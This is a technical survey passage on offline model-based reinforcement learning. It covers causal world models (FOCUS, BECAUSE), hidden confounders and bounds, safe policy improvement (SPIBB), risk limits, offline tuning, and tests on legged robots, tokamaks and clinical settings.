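Zhu and colleagues developed the FOCUS method for the wiper problem. Suppose each unit of braking lowers the car's speed by 1, and drivers turn the wipers up by almost exactly one unit for each unit of braking. A model that gives the brake a weight of 1 fits these records, but so does one that gives the brake $1-\lambda$ and the wipers $\lambda$, for any $\lambda$. A penalty on large weights, a common safeguard in training, favours splitting the effect between the brake and the wipers.

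In the linear case that Zhu and colleagues analyse, $\lambda$ would be about 1/3 here. The model would then predict that, on a dry day, the wipers slow the car a third as much as the brake really does, and that braking without wipers has two thirds of its true effect.

FOCUS tries to remove the wipers from the model's inputs:

1. For each current variable and each variable one step later, test whether the first still carries information about the second when the other current variables are held fixed.
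2. Where it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second. The arrow can only point forwards in time.
3. Train a separate network for each next-step variable, using only its parents as inputs.
4. Train a policy in this world model with MOPO, including MOPO's uncertainty penalty.

The result of step 1 depends on which variables are held fixed. With braking held fixed, the wipers don't help predict speed, so the test should rule them out as a cause. But holding another next-step variable fixed can create a false association. Suppose an alarm sounds if either the brakes overheat or a tyre loses pressure. When the alarm sounds and tyre pressure is normal, the brakes must have overheated, even though tyre pressure and brake temperature don't affect each other.

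With a million samples, FOCUS classified 99.3% of the possible arrows correctly. Accuracy fell to 65% when the test also held next-step variables fixed, and to 62% when the test could detect only linear relationships. The table compares average returns for FOCUS and ordinary MOPO on a toy driving task and a cart and pole.

| Data | Car, FOCUS | Car, MOPO | Cart and pole, FOCUS | Cart and pole, MOPO |
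|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.1 | −30.3 | 23.5 | 8.5 |
| Medium | −58.9 | −50.1 | 24.9 | 2.5 |
| Medium-replay | 86.2 | 46.2 | 49.2 | 43.4 |

The graph helped less on the medium-replay data than on the random data, probably because varied behaviour already weakens spurious correlations. Both methods failed on the car's medium data, which come from a single policy that follows nearly the same path every time. An independence test can separate the wipers from the brake only if drivers sometimes use one without the other.

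The test also needs a record of any common cause. If rain slowed the car and no sensor measured the rain, FOCUS could wrongly keep the wipers as a cause of the slowing.

Even a correct graph may exclude very few arrows. Zhu and colleagues tested only the cart and pole from a standard set of simulated robots, because each recorded step in these simulators combines many smaller physics steps, during which a change in one variable spreads to almost all the others. The correct graph then has nearly every possible arrow, and FOCUS becomes ordinary MOPO.

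The theory behind FOCUS gives only limited support for policies that depart from the data. It bounds the error in a policy's estimated value by a sum of terms. One grows with the share of inputs that are spurious, and a correct causal graph removes it. Another grows with the policy's KL divergence from the behaviour policy, and the graph does not affect it. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a divergence of 0.01, this term is about 2,800 times the largest reward, although no return can exceed 100 times that reward.

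Spurious inputs are much easier to remove once they have been identified. In one controlled study in the survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues, CausalPPO, a version of PPO built to ignore spurious features, reduced the performance gap by 99.8% to 100% on variants of the cart-and-pole task. This confirms the benefit of excluding such features, but the study did not test whether a learner can discover them in biased records.

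### BECAUSE: learning the features and the graph together

FOCUS assumes that each recorded variable is a meaningful quantity, such as speed. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *BECAUSE*, learn suitable features along with the graph. Their world model has the form

$$T(s'\mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^{\top} M\,\mu(s')$$

Here $\phi$ turns the state and action into a list of features, $\mu$ does the same for the next state, and the matrix $M$ connects the two lists. A zero in $M$ means the causal graph has no arrow between the corresponding features. Training alternates between improving the features and using independence tests to decide which entries of $M$ should be zero.

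BECAUSE also remains pessimistic. A separate network estimates how unfamiliar each transition is, and the planner subtracts this estimate from the predicted reward.

The method assumes that the same arrows hold in training and in use, even if other conditions change. Its performance guarantee resembles the one for pessimistic value iteration. One version of the margin of error is proportional to $\sqrt{\|M\|_0/n(s,a)}$, where $\|M\|_0$ is the number of arrows and $n(s,a)$ is the number of records of a state-action pair. If only 9 of 100 possible arrows exist, this margin is 30% of what it would be if all 100 did. Neither guarantee covers a policy that needs unrecorded actions.

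Lin and colleagues tested 18 combinations of task, data quality and test conditions. In Lift, a robot arm raises a cube whose colour is correlated with its position during training but not in the changed test. In Unlock, an agent collects a key and opens doors, and the changed test has more doors. In Crash, a traffic simulation, the aim is to cause collisions with pedestrians, and the changed test has a different number of pedestrians. The table gives success rates (%) under the changed conditions, and its first three rows are for expert data.

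| Task | MOPO | BECAUSE without causal discovery | BECAUSE without pessimism | BECAUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 72.4 | 66.1 | 58.3 | 93.7 |
| Unlock | 39.9 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 82.1 |
| Crash | 14.8 | 26.9 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| Average, all data qualities | 28.1 | 33.2 | 32.4 | 43.0 |

Removing causal discovery from BECAUSE lowered its average by about 10 points, and removing pessimism lowered it by about 11, so the causal graph improved the results but pessimism was still needed. The graph also did not fully protect against changed conditions. BECAUSE averaged 73.3% when conditions matched the training data and less when they changed. The drop was largest in Crash, from 95.3% to 20.7% with expert data.

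Lin and colleagues also aim to remove hidden confounding by weighting their estimates of $M$ by the behaviour policy's probability of taking the recorded action. This does not work if the same hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. By Bayes' rule, the weights then equal $P(u\mid s,a)$, which gives the recorded association again. For aggressive treatment in the clinical example, the weighted recovery rate is

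$$\frac{0.5\times0.1\times0.9 + 0.5\times0.9\times0.5}{0.5\times0.1 + 0.5\times0.9} = 0.54$$

The true rate under intervention is 0.70. The experiments are therefore better evidence about spurious correlations than about confounders.

### Why more records do not remove a confounder

The clinical records have at least two explanations. In one, hidden severity affects both treatment and recovery, and aggressive treatment helps. In another, there is no hidden cause, and aggressive treatment lowers the recovery rate from 75% to 54%. Both explanations produce the same records, so even unlimited data of this kind could not determine the treatment's effect. Statisticians say that such an effect is not *identified*.

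The safeguards described earlier do not detect this problem. All the networks in an ensemble would learn recovery rates near 54% and 75%, so their disagreement would be small. A penalty that shrinks as records accumulate would almost disappear. A density threshold would not help either, because both treatments are common in the data.

### Proxies for the hidden cause

Measuring a *proxy*, a variable that depends on the hidden cause, can help even though more records of the same kind do not. Suppose the records include a blood test that is high in 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of mildly ill ones. The result depends only on severity and affects neither the doctors' choice nor recovery.

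Among the patients who received aggressive treatment, 74% have a high result. If $q$ is the share of them who are severely ill, then

$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.74$$

and $q$ is 0.9. Of those who recovered, 70% have a high result, so the same calculation gives 225 severely ill and 45 mildly ill patients. The recovery rates with aggressive treatment are therefore 50% for severe illness and 90% for mild illness. Half of all patients have a high result, which implies that half are severely ill. Averaging the two rates gives the correct answer of 70%.

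This calculation divides by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the blood test were high in 52% of severe cases and 48% of mild ones, the divisor would be 0.04. A sampling error of one percentage point would change the estimated share of severe illness by 25 points, so a proxy has to be informative as well as available.

The example also assumes that the test's error rates are known. Methods that use two proxies can avoid this requirement under certain conditions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses the previous and current observations as proxies for a hidden context, such as a patient's frailty. Its formula recovers the expected reward of a policy without access to the context by replacing the division above with the inverse of a matrix estimated from the records.

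This works only if the hidden context persists. If it changes independently at every step, earlier observations contain no information about its current value. The correction also applies only to rewards. The transition model still averages over the context as it occurred under the recorded actions, so a confounder can bias its predictions of the next state.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos tested the method on simulated intensive-care patients with four recorded health states, three levels of treatment and two hidden risk profiles. Its policy earned about 1.4% more reward than one from a model that ignored confounding. The method also predicted patients' health more accurately from the second step onwards.

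However, the theorem does not cover this experiment. The theorem requires an invertible matrix that relates the previous observation to the full current state. Four health states and two risk profiles make eight full states, but there are only four possible observations, so the matrix is not square and has no inverse.

Two other studies in the survey report larger gains on small problems. PACE, which uses proxies to correct offline estimates, earned 65% more reward under confounding on one-step decisions about dosage, pricing and targeting. CAE-PPO, which infers the confounder from a whole trajectory, closed 101% of the gap between a standard learner and an "oracle" on tasks that included slot machines, blackjack and a small grid. These results support the idea of inferring a hidden cause, but the tasks are much simpler than treating a patient over time.

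### Bounds and a new use for pessimism

Without a suitable proxy, a learner can still calculate how good or bad each action could be. In the clinical example, half the patients received aggressive treatment, and 54% of them recovered. The records do not show how many of the other half would have recovered with the same treatment, so the share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The overall recovery rate with aggressive treatment is therefore between

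$$0.5\times0.54 + 0.5\times0 = 0.27 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5\times0.54 + 0.5\times1 = 0.77$$

The range for standard care is 37.5% to 87.5%. Both ranges are Manski bounds. Each contains the true value for its treatment (70% and 55%), but the ranges overlap, so they do not show which treatment is better. With two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, such ranges always overlap unless further assumptions are made.

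A learner that maximises the worst case chooses standard care, because at least 37.5% of patients would recover under it, compared with at least 27% under the alternative. In this example that choice is wrong, and the alternative's true recovery rate is 15 points higher. This is the pessimism used for thin data, extended to unknown causes. More records make the estimated ends of each range more precise, but they don't narrow the range itself.

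Delphic offline RL, which Pace, Yèche and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses this kind of pessimism. It compares several world models that fit the same records but have different hidden causes, and penalises actions whose values differ between them. For example, the two explanations of the clinical records give recovery rates of 54% and 70% for aggressive treatment. Lin and colleagues distinguish this "delphic" uncertainty from uncertainty caused by too little data or by randomness. In their experiments, Delphic averaged 27.5% success under changed conditions, about the same as MOPO. Those experiments mainly tested changes between training and use, so they are weak evidence about how well Delphic handles confounders.

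*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) applies bounds to tasks with many steps. Its method, Cau-CRL, trains a world model that takes as input both the action to evaluate and the action the demonstrator chose. When the two match, the model must reproduce the recorded result. When they differ, training pushes its prediction towards states from a separate set of unsuccessful demonstrations. A smoothness limit keeps predictions for similar actions similar.

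To simulate a step, Cau-CRL draws an action the demonstrator might have taken and predicts the result of the policy's own action given that choice. A critic learns from these simulated futures which actions lead to the goal, and an imitation term keeps the policy near the recorded actions. Huang and colleagues proved that the worst case over all models that match the records is a lower bound on the policy's true value, but the trained network only approximates this worst case. The theory also assumes that the hidden cause changes independently at every step, which is when Venkatesh and Malikopoulos's method fails.

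In the first test, a short corridor runs beside lava, and a wind that the learner cannot see sometimes makes it unsafe to move forward. The demonstrators could see the wind and usually waited for it to drop, while a few took a longer, safe route. Ordinary contrastive RL learned to take the corridor and succeeded in 51% of attempts. Cau-CRL took the safe route every time and succeeded in 92%.

A strict worst-case calculation would also penalise the turn onto the safe route, because few demonstrators took it. The method probably favours that route partly because of the smoothness limit and the unsuccessful demonstrations.

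In the second test, the shortest path crossed three swamp cells, each with a 30% chance of trapping the agent. Ordinary contrastive RL succeeded in 35% of attempts, close to the $0.7^3 = 34\%$ chance that all three cells are safe to cross. Cau-CRL always took the detour around them and succeeded in every attempt.

In the third test, Cau-CRL succeeded in 82% of attempts to steer a four-legged robot clear of falling rocks, compared with 63% for ordinary contrastive RL. The hidden danger was set once per episode, so this task does not match the theory's assumption. Cau-CRL also received extra training data in which the robot had to cross when the demonstrator would have waited, which exposed it to collisions. The result therefore does not show that Cau-CRL can learn about the danger from the demonstrations alone.

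## What the evidence shows about safety

In its third test, Cau-CRL learned to steer a robot away from falling rocks, which is safety in the everyday sense. Papers on offline RL also use "safety" for several more technical properties, and a method can have one without the others.

| Meaning of "safe" | What it requires | Methods that aim for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable training | Value estimates stay finite and returns do not collapse during training | BEAR, TD3+BC, IQL, RAVL, NEUBAY |
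| Lower bound | The estimated value of a policy is no higher than its true value | CQL, MOPO, MOReL, ROMBRL, Cau-CRL |
| Safe improvement | With high probability, the new policy does at least about as well as the behaviour policy | SPIBB, COMBO, tabular batch-constrained Q-learning |
| Limits on harm | A specified harm, such as the rate of collisions, stays below a stated limit | Constrained reinforcement learning |

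Stable training is little evidence that a policy is good, since a robot's training can be stable even if it only learns to stand still. A lower bound on the policy's value is more informative, but it proves an improvement only if it exceeds what the current operators achieve. If operators average a return of 50 and the lower bound for a new policy is 40, the policy's true value could be 45 or 90.

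Safe improvement usually refers to average return. Suppose operators get a return of 90 in every episode, while a new policy gets 100 in 99% of episodes and −500 in the rest. The new policy counts as an improvement because its average is 94, even though 1% of its episodes end in disaster.

Causal methods such as FOCUS, BECAUSE and MOOD-CRL do not add a guarantee of their own kind.

### SPIBB: changing only what the data support

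Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, developed the strictest of these approaches to safe improvement. Their method, SPIBB, needs to know the behaviour policy, which they call the baseline. It works as follows:

1. Count the records of each state-action pair.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than $N$ records as uncertain.
3. For uncertain pairs, copy the behaviour policy's probability exactly.
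4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
5. Recalculate the values under the new policy and repeat until the policy stops changing.

The table shows one state with 500 records and a threshold of $N = 10$. The last column is for a variant that can lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it.

| Action | Records | Estimated value | Behaviour policy | Greedy policy | SPIBB | Variant |
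|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 190 | 2 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 5 | −3 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The greedy policy relies entirely on an estimate from five records. SPIBB does not use that estimate to set probabilities, but it can freely shift probability between the two well-recorded actions. It therefore allows a large change wherever there are enough data, unlike a penalty on distance from the behaviour policy.

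Its guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_b) + \big[\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_b)\big] - \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

Here $\hat J$ is the return in a model fitted to the records, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The term in square brackets is the improvement the model predicts, and the last term is a margin for error. The user chooses the threshold $N$. A higher $N$ shrinks the margin but leaves fewer actions that the policy can change.

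The margin is very large in practice. One test problem was a grid with 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and no return above 1. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $N = 20$, one of the thresholds tested, the margin is about 128. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million records. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at the thresholds used, and the evidence for SPIBB comes from its experiments.

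Laroche and colleagues ran unusually thorough experiments. In each setting, they generated a new dataset and trained a new policy 100,000 times, then reported the average of the worst 1% of runs as well as the overall average. On the grid, ordinary learning beat the behaviour policy on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy. This happened even with large datasets, because some actions still had only one or two records.

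A method that penalised rarely recorded actions, much as MOPO penalises uncertain ones, had one of the best average results when the penalty's weight was 0.003. At 0.002 or below, the method behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 or above, the agent stayed in the middle of the grid and ignored the goal. Even at the best weight, some runs on small datasets were catastrophic. The SPIBB variant did better than the behaviour policy even in the worst 1% of runs.

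The variant without a proof of safety was generally safer in these tests than the version with one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) later improved on both the safety and the average performance of SPIBB at a threshold of 10.

SPIBB's caution can be a disadvantage when the behaviour policy is poor. In randomly generated problems with such a policy, ordinary learning did better on small datasets and was also safe, because almost any change to the policy was an improvement. With a very good behaviour policy, only the SPIBB methods remained safe in the worst 1% of runs.

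The guarantee covers only finite problems, and a confounder would invalidate it. For a simulated helicopter with continuous states, Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with a measure of how close the recorded states were. When the threshold was at least 8, this method improved on the behaviour policy across 300 runs, on average and in the worst 10% of runs. Ordinary deep Q-learning did worse than the behaviour policy on average.

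SPIBB achieves this by giving up extrapolation. It never raises the probability of an action that rarely appears in the data, so it cannot learn that an action the operators avoided is good.

### Rare disasters and explicit limits

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction of outcomes. Laroche and colleagues apply it to training runs, to measure how bad a policy can be when the dataset is unlucky, while Fukazawa and colleagues apply it to the returns of a single policy, to measure how bad an unlucky episode can be. The operators do better on this second measure than the policy that earned 100 or −500, because their worst 10% of episodes average 90, compared with 40 for the policy.

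RAMAC trains a critic to predict the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. The policy maximises the average of the worst outcomes, while an imitation term keeps it near the recorded actions. On versions of D4RL with added randomness, RAMAC improved the average of the worst 10% of returns, and its overall average remained competitive on most tasks.

A better worst case is still different from a limit on harm. Constrained reinforcement learning gives each step a cost $c$ as well as a reward, and solves

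$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \kappa$$

If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, a limit of $\kappa = 0.001$ allows one collision per 1,000 episodes. Subtracting a penalty from the reward does not enforce such a limit. If a collision lowers the reward by 50 and a shortcut raises it by 1, taking the shortcut raises the average reward even when it leads to a collision in 1% of episodes.

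Checking a strict safety limit takes many episodes. With no collisions in $n$ episodes, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 collision-free episodes. These episodes must come from the new policy, but the dataset contains only episodes of the old one. An offline learner can therefore only estimate the new policy's collision rate, and this estimate is unreliable wherever its reward estimates are.

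The usual scores on D4RL, NeoRL and OGBench measure return or success, so a high score is no evidence that a policy stays within a separate limit on harm.

### Tuning and unlucky runs

These scores are too favourable even as evidence about returns, because NEUBAY, MOPO and many others choose settings by running trained policies in the true environment and then report the best result. A hospital cannot test 20 candidate policies on patients to find out which one works.

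Picking the best result also inflates the score. Suppose 20 settings all have a true score of 50, and each is measured with a random error whose standard deviation is 5. The highest of the 20 measurements will average about 59.

Average scores can also hide bad runs. Ni and colleagues trained NEUBAY on Hopper's random data with six different random seeds, and the scores had a mean of 24.5 and a standard deviation of 28.5. Four runs scoring 6 and two scoring 61 would give almost the same figures. Someone who trains a single policy could therefore get a score far below the mean. On the same data, VIPO had a mean of 33.4 and a standard deviation of 1.9.

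NEUBAY's results also vary widely in its clearest success, on Walker2d's medium data, where its standard deviation was 23.0 and the next-best method's was 0.4. NEUBAY is better on average, but a cautious user with no way to test the policy might reasonably prefer the other method.

### Choosing and predicting a policy's performance offline

A user of offline reinforcement learning needs a way to choose settings and an estimate of how well the resulting policy will work. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods for this, SOReL and TOReL.

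SOReL trains an ensemble of world models and a policy with memory, as NEUBAY does. It chooses the settings of the world models by estimating a quantity called the posterior information loss. For models with Gaussian predictions, this is

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathcal{E} + \mathcal{V}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction and $\mathcal{V}$ is the variance between its members, both scaled by the noise in the environment. SOReL looks for a small total in which the two parts are about equal. For example, an ensemble with $\mathcal{E} = 0.020$ and $\mathcal{V} = 0.002$ is overconfident, because its error is much larger than its disagreement. One with 0.012 and 0.010 has the same total but gives a better warning of its mistakes.

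SOReL then trains policies with different settings, runs each policy in models drawn from the ensemble, and keeps the one with the highest median return. That median is also its prediction of the real return, and the spread of returns indicates how reliable the prediction is.

Fellows and colleagues proved that the policy's shortfall from the best possible return is at most

$$2R_{\max}\,\sup_\pi\sqrt{1-\exp\Big(-\frac{\mathcal{I}^\pi}{1-\gamma}\Big)}$$

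where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible shortfall. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a loss of 0.01, the bound is 1.59 times $R_{\max}$ and so excludes nothing. Bringing it down to 10% of $R_{\max}$ would take a loss of about 0.000025.

The bound also uses the loss along the paths that policies would take, but SOReL has to estimate the error $\mathcal{E}$ from the dataset. A mistake outside the data shows up only if the networks disagree about it, which is also the main weakness of uncertainty penalties.

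Its predictions were still much more accurate than those of fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that trains a critic to estimate a fixed policy's value. The table gives the average absolute error in the predicted return.

| Task | SOReL | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 120 | 470 |
| Hopper | 70 | 550 |

The HalfCheetah figures cover only the dataset sizes at which SOReL's two loss terms were well balanced, a filter that a user could also apply without running the policy. But Fellows and colleagues collected these datasets to give broad coverage, which makes prediction easier than it would be with a cautious operator's narrow records. On Hopper, the predicted returns remained widely spread, so a user would have had reason to be careful.

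TOReL uses the same world models to choose settings for other methods, such as IQL and MOPO. Its predicted returns can be too high or too low, as long as they rank the candidate policies correctly. Fellows and colleagues tested it on 28 combinations of method and dataset, and found a strong, statistically significant correlation between predicted and real returns on 18 of them.

On five D4RL datasets, settings selected with TOReL did at least as well as those selected with four standard evaluation methods. Tuning settings by trial and error in the environment took 5,000 to 36,000 extra samples to match TOReL on four tasks, and did not match it on Walker2d within the tested budget.

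TOReL is therefore a practical replacement for much of the usual tuning in the simulator. But a user cannot tell from the returns in the model alone whether their case is like the ten without a strong, significant correlation. Choosing the policy with the highest predicted return can also favour one that exploits an error in the models.

### World models on walking robots

The strongest evidence from outside simulation comes from robots. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a walking policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from about an hour of recordings (180,000 transitions) of the real machine. They used an ensemble and a penalty like MOPO's.

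During data collection, the robot also had an explicit safety limit. A separate program predicted where each random walking command would take it and replaced any command that would lead outside a rectangular area. The learned policy had no part in this check.

Li and colleagues present a video of the trained policy walking on the real robot but report no success rate. They found that real recordings alone were not enough for fully stable training, because the recordings did not label when a foot touched the ground. Adding simulated data helped, although the aim was to do without a physics simulator.

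Their tests show that the useful range for the penalty's weight can be narrow. A weight of 1 worked. With weights of 0.5 or less, policies did well in the world model, but the robot often fell or collided when they were tested. With weights of 2 or more, the robot often stood still or barely moved.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) independently examined the released version of this world model, using simulated data and a separately built physics model. Predictions on which the ensemble disagreed more tended to have larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the predicted standard deviation would be about 17 times too small.

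A penalty can still discourage the worst predictions when it only ranks them correctly, but estimates this small would not support MOPO's lower bound.

Singh also found that better predictions did not ensure better walking. After further training on new physics data, all 18 copies of the released model predicted both the next step and the next eight steps more accurately than the original, but policies trained in 13 of the copies still failed. Low prediction error on held-out records is therefore weak evidence that a world model is safe to train in.

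Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, report success rates on real hardware. They tested a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg under two conditions outside the range of its original training, carrying a 15 kg load and walking on oiled ground. Their method had four steps:

1. Train a policy and a world model in a physics simulator.
2. Record about 30 minutes on the real robot in each condition, using 20 different policies.
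3. Adjust the world model to fit these recordings.
4. Train the policy further inside the adjusted model, with a penalty on uncertainty and no more use of the robot.

| Condition | Original policy | Adapted policy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 kg load | 0 of 5 trials | 4 of 5 trials |
| Oiled ground | 0 of 5 trials | 5 of 5 trials |

The improvement is clear, but five trials are too few to show that the policy is highly reliable. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is between 28% and 99% with the load, and above 48% on oil. The conditions also favoured offline learning, because the policy could already walk and the researchers could choose which recordings to make.

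Collecting data from a variety of policies was important. When all the data came from one policy, the world model predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy immediately collapsed in the physics simulator. In a separate simulated test with 40,000 transitions per dataset, the normalised return rose from 0.15 with data from one policy to 0.42 with 50 policies and 0.90 with 320.

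Dai and colleagues also varied the penalty and the length of the rollouts in simulation. The table gives success rates (%).

| Penalty weight | Rollout length | With the load | On a slippery surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 steps | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| 0 | 100 steps | 94.4 | 77.6 |
| 10 | 100 steps | 83.4 | 60.4 |
| 1 | 10 steps | 91.2 | 86.6 |
| 1 | 1,000 steps | 71.4 | 12.6 |

A moderate penalty was better than none, particularly on the slippery surface. Unlike NEUBAY's, these rollouts had a fixed length of 1,000 steps, long enough for errors to accumulate.

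### Fusion reactors and hospitals

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to confine the hot plasma needed for nuclear fusion. Tokamaks suit offline RL because experiments on them are expensive and years of records are available. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) includes an experiment on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) refers to tests on the same machine, where policies trained in a learned model controlled the plasma effectively.

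The second of these papers also provides a benchmark for comparing methods, but the benchmark does not run on the real machine. It relies on 25 networks trained on about 18,000 past runs of DIII-D. The same networks generate the training data and score the finished policies. If they share an error in modelling the plasma, a policy can exploit it in training and still receive a high score.

The fusion results for ROMBRL have the same limitation. Chen and colleagues replayed control sequences from DIII-D through a learned model to produce 111,305 transitions, then scored policies in a noisy version of that model. The results show how well each method performs under added noise, but do not measure errors in the learned model. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) likewise builds a simulator from past runs of another tokamak,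 to train a controller for its magnets.

In medicine, a direct test would mean treating patients with an unproven policy, so researchers often try to estimate its value from existing records. One approach gives more weight to patients whose doctors made the choices the new policy would have made. Suppose the policy agrees with the doctors on 70% of decisions, independently each time. Over 20 decisions, it matches every decision for only $0.7^{20} \approx 0.08\%$ of patients, or about 8 in 10,000, and the estimate depends on those few. Laroche and colleagues note that the data needed for such estimates can grow exponentially with the length of the task. A confounder would also bias the estimates, and more records would not remove that bias.

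A simulator avoids the shortage of matching patients, but it replaces real responses with predictions, as in the heart pump and intensive care experiments described earlier.

### Changed environments and causal methods

A policy may also face conditions that differ from those in its records, as the two-legged robot did. In *Cross-Domain Generalization with Reverse Dynamics Models in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Stoyanova and Tavakol studied this using altered versions of Hopper and Walker2d, such as ones with heavier or lighter bodies. They cite evidence that BCQ, CQL and IQL transfer poorly to new environments, and that more varied data help more than larger datasets.

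Their method, CARI, uses a world model that runs backwards. Given a recorded state, it predicts which earlier states and actions could have led there. Every imagined route therefore ends at a state in the data, whereas a route imagined forwards can end somewhere the data doesn't cover. CARI also estimates properties such as body mass from recent movements, so its predictions can adapt. On four variants of each robot, it matched or outperformed earlier methods that use backward models.

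Causal methods should have the greatest advantage when conditions change. BECAUSE outperformed MOPO under changed conditions, but its success rate still fell sharply in the traffic task.

The results for CoDA, MoCoDA, FOCUS, BECAUSE and MOOD-CRL all come from simulators. In several cases, the researchers also knew the causal structure in advance or wrote the rule for when objects interact. These results provide no direct evidence that a causal model can safely guide a physical robot, a reactor or a patient's treatment beyond the recorded behaviour. The robot experiments by Li and by Dai provide some evidence about safety beyond the recorded behaviour, but they used ensembles and uncertainty penalties without a causal graph.
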